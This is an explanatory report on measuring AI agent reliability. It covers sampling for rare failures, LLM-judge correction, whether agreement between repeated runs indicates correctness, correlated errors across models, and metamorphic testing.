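Random samples are a poor way to find rare failures. If the agent refunds the wrong person once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such an error. The shop would have to review about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n shortcut, demonstrating this by observation alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. They also exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the rest.

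Stratified sampling makes better use of the manager's time when the shop knows where mistakes are likely or costly. The shop divides its runs into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose 5% of runs involve refunds over $200:

| Stratum | Share of all runs | Runs reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds over $200 | 5% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Everything else | 95% | 100 | 1 | 1% |

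To estimate the overall error rate, the shop weights each stratum's error rate by its share of all runs: 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.55%. Dividing 13 errors by 200 reviews would give 6.5%, which is far too high because large refunds are overrepresented in the sample.

A simple random sample of 200 would include only about ten large refunds. With a 12% error rate, more than a quarter of the time none of those ten would contain an error. Sampling more large refunds makes this less likely, but the manager then reviews fewer ordinary runs, so the standard error of the overall estimate (its typical distance from the truth) rises from about 0.87 to 0.96 percentage points.

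The shop can also group runs that broke an invariant or contradicted another run into their own stratum. It must still sample the remaining runs, because they contain the stable errors.

### Chatbots and voting rules

Voting rules are a good subject for ground truth because election offices publish the correct answers. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were giving wrong voting information before the November midterms. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures from a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three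 and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the developer and consumer interfaces and found similar results.

*Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of news reports, gives an error rate of only 5.1% for voter questions of all kinds. That overall figure doesn't show how much worse the chatbots did on practical questions, where a mistake can make someone lose their vote.

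*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, shows how to build an answer key. The researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Before any grading, they wrote complete answers from official election websites, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts then graded the replies. Of the English replies, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Only 55% of the Spanish replies were accurate and complete.

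The separate category for outdated answers helps identify one cause of errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English replies. But the researchers asked each question only once, so they can't tell which errors a model would repeat. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably raised the error rates.

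States United's *AI and Elections* reports much better results. In autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In early 2026 it found none in 402 responses, but at least 79 of those were bare lists of links, which make no claims that could be wrong. The rest came from a small set of questions, nearly all about three states, so they don't rule out errors elsewhere. ChatGPT also left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, but States United counted these answers as incomplete rather than inaccurate.

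All of these studies concern chatbots that answered questions, so their error rates don't carry over to agents, but testing agents against ground truth takes the same work of preparing an answer key.

### Cost and ageing

Writing the tasks and having experts review the results take more effort than running the tests. In 2024, the models in τ-bench cost $0.61 per shop task, including the simulated customer. The τ-bench paper describes writing the tasks as difficult because it takes a deep understanding of both the business and the agents. Expert review is also slow. At ten minutes per trace, 200 reviews take the support manager more than 33 hours.

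The answers also go out of date. Candidates in Arizona were still entering the race while States United was collecting its data, so a complete list could be missing candidates a week later. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that answers they graded as accurate in mid-June may no longer be accurate.

If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the correct result changes for every test in which the goods arrived between 15 and 30 days ago. The other tests stay valid, so somebody has to find the ones that need updating. A program that calculates the correct results from the current policy can save this work, but a mistake in the program then puts the same error into many tests.

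The shop could instead freeze everything in its simulated copy, including the date, prices and policy. The answers then never go out of date, and results remain comparable from month to month. But the copy gradually stops matching the real shop, so success there is weak evidence that an agent can apply this week's prices. Regular reviews of live runs avoid this problem because the manager judges each run by the policy in force that day.

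### Combining expert and automatic labels

An LLM judge can grade all 10,000 of a month's runs for far less than an expert would charge, but it makes systematic mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of expert labels to measure those mistakes and subtract them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

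θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ_j (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

Here p̂ is the share of runs that the judge marks as wrong in a large sample of n. In a separate random sample of m runs, Ŷ_j is the judge's label for run j and Y_j is the expert's, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. If the judge marks 8% of all runs as wrong, but in the smaller sample it exceeds the expert's rate by 4.5 points, the corrected estimate is 3.5%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, assuming that the experts are right. Its variance is

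p(1 − p)/n + Var(Ŷ − Y)/m

where p is the judge's true rate of "wrong" labels.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that every additional judged example reduces the variance without adding bias. That is true, but more judging shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how often the judge and the expert disagree, and it can make the result worse than using no judge at all. Suppose the expert again finds 6 wrong results in 200, and two different judges each grade those runs and 10,000 others:

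| | Expert alone | With judge A | With judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct runs marked wrong (of 194) | – | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong runs missed (of 6) | – | 1 | 1 |
| Other 10,000 runs marked wrong | – | 8% | 3.2% |
| Estimated error rate | 3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 1.21 | 1.65 | 0.73 |

With Judge B added, the estimate is as precise as one based on about 550 expert reviews alone. Adding Judge A makes the estimate less precise, even though it agrees with the expert on 94.5% of runs. It disagrees with the expert 11 times, while the agent made only 6 errors. The rarer the agent's failures are, the more accurate a judge must be for adding it this way to improve the estimate.

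Judges may fall well short of that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots' answers. People also disagree with one another about preferences, so a judge would probably do better on a clear refund policy. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, then using those predictions to filter the judge's labels.

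The same approach can show where failures occur. *LUCID* (2026) combines automatic ratings of every reasoning step with expert labels for a sample of them to estimate how a step's soundness depends on its other features. A shop could use this method to find out whether mistakes become more common late in a conversation.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of expert labels needed for a given precision. It accepts automatic ratings alone where the question is well defined and mistakes do little harm, but keeps experts as the standard for matters such as safety and mental health. If the shop changes the agent or the judge, the old sample of expert labels no longer measures the judge's current mistakes, so the manager has to review a new one.

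## Whether agreement between runs is evidence of correctness

Three runs of an agent cost far less than ten minutes of the support manager's time, so the shop would like to trust a result whenever several runs produce it. Agreement between runs is good evidence that a result is right if most wrong results change from one run to the next, but weak evidence if most wrong results stay the same.

### A vendor's claim and its critics

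AgentStatus, a vendor that checks other companies' agents from the outside, writes, "Most wrong agents give themselves away." It argues that models are nondeterministic and react to wording, context and the order of a conversation, so an agent that is wrong will usually contradict itself. It may quote one price in the morning and another in the afternoon, or make sense at the start of a conversation and become incoherent by the twelfth turn. AgentStatus gives no data to support "most", and it has a commercial interest in the claim because its checks work without an answer key.

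The company concedes that its checks will pass an agent that gives everyone the same wrong answer and breaks no written rule. It proposes to add a rule against each such error once someone discovers it, and to have experts grade a sample of runs to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

The dispute is therefore about the size of this remainder. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, argue that stable errors persist as models grow, while other errors become rarer. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, add that a company relying on agreement will certify most of its errors as reliable answers. On this view, stable errors are the dangerous ones because nobody has a reason to recheck them.

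### Mehta's 8,000 runs

The most direct evidence on agents comes from *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026). Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one text. Each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of which were relevant. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 8,000 runs.

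Mehta calls a question consistent for a model if its ten runs contain at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contain four or more. These labels don't depend on the agent's answers.

| Model | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy on inconsistent questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
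| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Easy questions could explain this gap, since they tend to produce both uniform runs and right answers. Mehta rated each question's difficulty by the average success of all four models and compared only questions of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. When Mehta statistically controlled for difficulty across all 200 questions, consistency was still clearly linked to accuracy for the other three models, but not for Claude (a correlation of 0.01).

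Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude got more than 90% of the easy questions right whether or not its runs were uniform. In any case, the control matters more for explaining the gap than for using it, because the shop doesn't know in advance how hard a request is. Varied runs can be a useful warning even if they only show that the request is difficult.

On the 36 hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the four models, which did worse when they were consistent. Models were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently from the key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real errors that the models gave consistently. The reversal disappeared with a more lenient scoring method.

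A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that lowering the temperature can make an agent more consistent without making it more accurate. Mehta lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero on 20 of the questions. The average number of different action sequences in five runs fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini, but accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini. If the settings force every run to be the same, agreement between runs is not evidence that the answer is correct.

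### Voting or abstaining

The shop could use repeated runs to take a majority vote, or it could act only when all runs agree and pass every other request to its staff. Researchers call the latter abstention or selective prediction. Mehta simulated both with three runs per question:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
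| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added 0 to 2 percentage points. Answering only when all runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but only about one point for Gemini.

A vote can correct an error only if the right answer is more common than the wrong one. This is often true of reasoning problems that a model solves in a single reply, and earlier research found that voting improved results on them by 5 to 17 points. Mehta suggests that agents benefit less because an early wrong action, such as a search for the wrong person, sends the rest of the run in the wrong direction. This can only be part of the explanation, since voting would still help if most runs avoided the wrong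 search, so the runs must also tend to make the same mistake.

The gains from abstention are smaller than they look, because the agent skips the questions on which it is least reliable. With one run per question, Claude gets 18 or 19 of 100 questions wrong. With the unanimity rule, it answers 62, gets 7 or 8 of those wrong and hands the other 38 to staff. A single run would have answered about 27 of those 38 correctly. The rule more than halves the number of wrong answers, but most of the work it creates for staff is unnecessary. That may still be worthwhile for large refunds.

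Adding more runs removes few of the remaining errors. When Mehta required five runs to agree instead of three, Claude's accuracy rose only from 87.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-5's from 88.1% to 90.2%.

Three runs also reveal little about how stable an answer is. Mehta derives a general limit from Hoeffding's inequality. If s is the true probability of the most common answer and ŝ is its share in k independent runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ

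|ŝ − s| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2k)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.78 with three runs and 0.43 with ten. The limit is conservative, but under it three matching runs guarantee almost nothing about the next hundred.

### How many errors were consistent

Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 10% of the questions received consistent but wrong answers. The models differed much more in the share of their errors that were of this kind. Mehta reports 61% for Claude and 25% for Llama, and the paper's other figures imply about 46% for GPT-5 and 32% for Gemini.

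AgentStatus's claim therefore looks right for Llama and Gemini, and wrong for Claude, which was the most accurate of the four. These percentages depend on the definition of "consistent". If an agent reaches the same wrong answer by many routes, the customer sees a stable error, but Mehta would not count it as one. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found signs of this on questions that its agent consistently got wrong, where the number of steps varied about twice as much, relative to the average, as on questions it usually got right. If this holds more widely, comparing traces could reveal some errors that comparing answers would miss. However, the groups of questions were small, and the researchers chose them after seeing the results.

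Mehta's questions are also more like quiz questions than work tasks. Mehta ran the four models on 50 coding tasks, but for most of these tasks reported only how much the runs varied, not which runs succeeded, so we can't tell from those runs whether consistency predicts success in coding.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues defined stable errors by the answers themselves. They first recorded a model's answer at a temperature of zero, r₀, and then drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. An error is self-consistent if r₀ is wrong and

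r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ r₀

where ≡ means that two answers have the same meaning. To decide this, they used software that checks whether each answer implies the other. A single deviating sample is enough to make the error inconsistent.

They counted both kinds of error for nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in a hundred answers, and a large one makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share rises from 25% to 50%.

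The group then tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. One of them, semantic entropy, is a popular way to turn disagreement into a score. The software samples several answers, ten in this study, and groups those that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the simplest version of the score is

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

If the refund agent answers "30 days" seven times and "60 days" three times, the entropy H is 0.61 nats. If all ten runs give the same answer, H is 0 even when that answer is wrong.

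Tan and colleagues measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

That collapse isn't very surprising, because these errors were selected for having samples that all agreed, so their entropy had to be close to zero. Right answers often vary a little and so have higher entropy, which is how the score can fall below that of a coin flip. The results for a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, are more informative because it doesn't look at agreement. Its AUROC still fell from 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent errors to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors seem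 to resemble right answers inside the model too.

All of these models date from 2024. Their error counts are history, but more recent studies have found the same problem in newer models.

### What newer models show

Zhang and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from professional finance exams and on calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as translating the question, reordering its options or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each type of change. They checked whether the model answered the original question correctly and how well its answers to the original and the variants agreed.

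| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers agree | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Answers differ | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Answers that differed were almost six times as likely to be wrong, which a defender of AgentStatus could cite. But 60% of all the errors (1,213 of 2,014) occurred where the answers agreed. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant.

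These findings are compatible, and a short calculation shows why. Let e be the overall error rate, s the share of wrong answers that are stable, and c the share of right answers that are stable. Then the error rate among answers that agree is

e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)·c)

Here e is 8.7%, s is 60% and c is 92.5%, which gives the 5.8% in the table. Agreement reduced the chance of an error by only a third, because most of the wrong answers were stable too. Disagreement is much stronger evidence, because few right answers were unstable. A company can reasonably treat disagreement as a warning of a possible error without taking agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

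Zhang and colleagues also stress that the result hardly changes with the level of agreement they require. This adds little evidence, because four answers can agree or differ in only five patterns, so the agreement score can take only a few values. The group drew 200 questions from each of four collections, and a single question that is often answered wrongly can appear in the table many times, so the errors aren't independent.

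On harder questions, agreement is even weaker evidence of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On most questions in GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, but for 48% of those questions that answer was wrong. In a small check on 48 questions, 36% of the high-agreement answers from the newer Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong. Ding warns that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

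Part of this agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same choice in every order for only 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. A metamorphic test will therefore reveal some errors that no number of identical runs would.

In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied a concept more consistently were more prone to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for the models' benchmark scores.

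### Reasoning makes wrong answers converge

Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, which could make their errors more or less stable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this effect with Qwen3, a model in which users can switch reasoning on and off. This avoided comparing a reasoning model with an older one that also differs in size and training. Two sizes of Qwen3 answered each question eight times in both modes.

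Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the score is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With three wrong answers of "14 days" and two of "60 days", C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. Reasoning raised the average score in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks and two model sizes). On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's average rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The effect remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the removal of easy errors doesn't fully explain it.

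Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so voting still helped. On the mathematics problems, it achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, with or without reasoning.

These results fit GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Google DeepMind's easy questions, where more reasoning made its answers more consistent but didn't change the share of questions it always got wrong.

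### Longer tasks bring back instability

The best evidence for AgentStatus's side comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs, and measured the share due to variance. For a check that an agent passes with probability p, the split is simple:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

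The left side is the failure rate. The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. A check that the agent always fails contributes only bias. For a collection of checks, the group divides the total variance by the total error and calls the result error-incoherence.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini each attempted every task at least 30 times. The tasks were science questions, safety questions and real programming problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. On all three types, the share of error due to variance rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. The difficulty of longer tasks doesn't fully explain this, because among runs of the same task, the variance share was also higher in those with more actions than usual, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

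The two studies compare different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Althoubi's. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off for the same questions, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of models that were already reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for most models, which agrees with Althoubi. More reasoning before a single answer may make an agent more stable, but an agent that has to take 50 actions has more opportunities to make a mistake.

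Benchmarks of newer agents confirm that many tasks have mixed results:

- *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, found both successes and failures in 28% of its combinations of model and task over three attempts. The result changed on 33 of 85 tasks for Gemini, but on only 8 for Astra.
- *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, found mixed results in 30.6% of 876 combinations. When a failed run left out a required step, most models had carried out that step in another run of the same task more often than not.
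- *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents analytical tasks with several stages. On one class of task, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three.

These percentages include tasks that the agents always completed, so they don't show what share of the errors is unstable. The scores published in AeroCopilotBench narrow down that share for one model, qwen3.7-max, which succeeded in 58.9% of runs and completed 50.7% of the 73 tasks in all three runs. Between 60% and 90% of its failed runs must therefore have been on tasks that it failed every time. For gemini-3.5-flash, which had almost the same success rate, the same calculation gives a range of 17% to 78%.

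*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks and had mixed results on 35. The 83 tasks account for about 81% of failed runs. But an agent that always fails a task doesn't necessarily repeat the same error. If it writes a different faulty program each time, comparing the programs would reveal the problem, even though every run is marked as a failure.

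### Asking a different model

If one model repeats an error, a model from another company might not. The shop could have a second agent handle each request in its simulated copy and compare the two refunds. Tan and colleagues, who recommend a version of this, found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When they added a probe that read a second model's activations, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

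Later evidence from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. The paper compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even if they came from different companies.

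The figures of 9.6% and 60% are compatible because the first is a share of all the first model's errors, including those on questions that the second model got right. If a second model is wrong on only 16% of the first model's errors and then makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the overlap is 9.6%. In that case, the second model's accuracy, rather than its independence, is the shop's main protection. Tan and colleagues also used questions without answer options, which leave more ways to be wrong, and required the second model to repeat the error in every sample.

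Zhang and colleagues found that current models share errors too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 159 stable errors in common on 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models failed on the same question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

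Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much independence is worth. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models err independently on 10% and 5% of false claims, they will both err on 0.5% of them. Using one type of probe on 15 open models, the group measured an average error correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. At the same error rates, these correlations would raise the rate of shared errors to 2.2% and 2.9%, so in theory choosing models from different families helps a little. The measured rate of shared errors was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them, but with another type of probe it was higher across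 families.

The group also used the argument from contradiction to test two models at once, giving both of them pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, this shows that they share an error, even without an answer key. But if both accept only the false claim, the test can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

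### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with agents

Software engineers debated this long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having several teams write the same program independently and using the output most versions agreed on. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran each version on a million random inputs. Multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

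Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entrance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of the programs had the same bug. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

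Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. More than two-thirds of all possible groups made no errors.

Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173 failures. More than half of the programs were also free of errors, so many groups contained at least two error-free programs. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because most of their members shared a bug.

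Ron and colleagues traced some of the other errors to an ambiguity in the specification. The shop's policy is likely to cause similar errors. If "within 30 days" is unclear, three models from three companies may all misread it in the same way, and a vote will then select the misreading.

### What would settle the matter

The missing number is s, the share of errors that are stable, for current agents doing real work. Suppose the refund agent is wrong in 3% of cases and its right results are stable 90% of the time. The formula from the finance questions then gives:

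| Share of errors that are stable | Error rate when runs agree |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 3.0% |

Agreement removes more than two-thirds of the risk in the first case but none in the last, where wrong results are as stable as right ones. If wrong results were more stable than right ones, agreement would be evidence of error.

None of the studies measures this share for agents that change real records. Mehta's figures are the closest for agents, but they come from quiz questions and count routes rather than results. Zhang and colleagues' figures cover newer models and compare answers, but those models used no tools. Success rates on newer agent benchmarks show which tasks agents fail repeatedly, but not whether they reach the same wrong result each time.

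The shop could measure the share itself. The support manager would review a random sample of live runs. The shop would then repeat only the wrong ones, say ten times each, in a copy of its system restored to the original state. It would reword the request in some repetitions and compare the refunds rather than the marks. An error would count as stable if the same wrong refund came back nearly every time.

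The runs would be easy to repeat, but finding enough errors would take a long time. If 30 out of 60 errors were stable, the 95% confidence interval for the share of stable errors would still run from 38% to 62%. At an error rate of 3%, the manager would have to review about 2,000 runs to find 60 errors, which would take more than 330 hours at ten minutes per run.

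## How many faults the tests find, and how many alarms are false

Metamorphic tests take far less of the support manager's time than a review of 2,000 runs, but somebody has to look into every alarm they raise. Their value depends on how many faults they find and how many of their alarms are false. The best measurements of both come from tests of language models that answer in text, without tools.

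### Half a million tests on three older models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers for metamorphic relations that apply to language software. They collected 191 relations from 44 of the papers and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. The tool uses ordinary code for simpler changes to the text, such as adding typos or an irrelevant sentence. For harder changes, such as paraphrasing, it uses a language model.

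The group took 1,000 examples from each of four standard tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things. It ran 561,267 tests in total on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all of which are now old models.

On average, 18% of the tests violated their metamorphic relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, and it varied much more between metamorphic relations, from 0% to 80%. The models did worst when a test swapped two names in a one-way relationship. If a model labels Bowie as the singer of a song, it should give the reverse relationship when the song comes first, but the models usually didn't.

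### Checking the tests against an answer key

The examples came with labels written by people, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether each answer to the original, or source, input was right:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(These are rounded averages over several breakdowns of the results, so they add up to 101%, and the violations come to slightly more than 18%.)

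The source answer was wrong in about 37 tests out of 100, and the metamorphic test flagged only 10 of those 37. In the other 27, the model's answers still satisfied the relation, often because the model made a similar mistake both times.

Even 10 out of 37 is probably too high. In the task about relations between people or things, many texts had several correct answers, and the group picked one at random as the answer key. The models' answers didn't match that key 87% of the time, so many of the answers counted as wrong were probably right. In the other three tasks combined, the tests flagged about one wrong answer in five.

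The tests also caught a smaller share of the most accurate model's errors. By the paper's rounded figures, they flagged about 28% of Hermes 2's wrong answers but only 19% of GPT-4's. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that stable errors make up a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes.

In 11% of the tests, the relation failed even though the source answer was right. Some of these failures may be real faults rather than false alarms, because the answer key covers only the source input. If both inputs call for the same answer and the source answer is right, a different answer to the changed input must be wrong.

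*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o receives a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and a question about which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". When the tool added extra spaces, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

A tester with labels could have caught this fault without comparing the two answers. Extra spaces don't change the question, so the label "unknown" applies to both versions, and the tester could check each answer against it. The extra input exposed the fault, and the tester needs the comparison only when there are no labels.

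### Four alarms in ten were false

To find out how many of the violations were false alarms, Cho and colleagues examined about three for each combination of model, task and relation. The paper gives the total examined as 937 in one place and 967 in another, and reports that about 60% were real faults.

The audit gave equal weight to a relation that failed in 1% of tests and one that failed in 80%, so this figure isn't the share of real faults among all violations. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester can therefore avoid many false alarms by choosing relations carefully.

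The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that failed to preserve or alter its meaning as intended. In one case, automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. A typo that turned order 4417 into order 4471 would be worse for the refund agent, which should then refuse the refund because that order belongs to somebody else.

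Other false alarms came from the comparison of answers. Like de Zarzà and colleagues, LLMORPH scores the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their vectors. It treats the answers as equivalent if the cosine is above 0.8. For metamorphic relations that require different answers, it treats them as different if the cosine is below 0.4. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software didn't match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same thing. In the task about relations, 24% arose because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

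A threshold below 0.8 would accept more ways of saying "unknown", but it might also treat "30 days" and "60 days" as the same answer because their text is so similar. Cho and colleagues chose thresholds that kept 75% of the real faults in a trial sample, knowing they would miss the rest. The comparison caused no false alarms where a model had to choose one of three fixed labels.

The group also reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Counting the original run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten, and 28% failed every time. Keeping only the failures that recur every time doesn't reliably remove false alarms. Alarms caused by a faulty change to the input recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for real faults. If the change turns the input into a different question, a model that answers both questions correctly will fail the test in every run.

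False alarms may also make up a larger share of all alarms for better agents. Suppose 3% of rewordings change what a customer is asking for, so the agent is right to give different results. In 1,000 pairs, this produces 30 false alarms. An agent that contradicts itself on 18% of the other 970 pairs adds about 175 real alarms, so 15% of all alarms are false. A better agent that contradicts itself on only 2% adds about 19, so 61% are false.

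For this reason, it makes sense to check the rewordings before running the tests. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts, uses an LLM judge to check 100 samples of each type of change on each benchmark. Three experts also label 35 samples for the changes most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and deleted small words. The shop could do the same with a few dozen rewordings of each type, which would take much less time than investigating alarms.

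### Rewording with formal logic

Another way to prevent false alarms is to make changes that can't alter the meaning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, start with reasoning problems that exist both in English and as logical formulas. Their program changes the formula according to a law of logic, and a language model then translates the result back into English. One such law is contraposition:

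∀x (B(x) → F(x)) ≡ ∀x (¬F(x) → ¬B(x))

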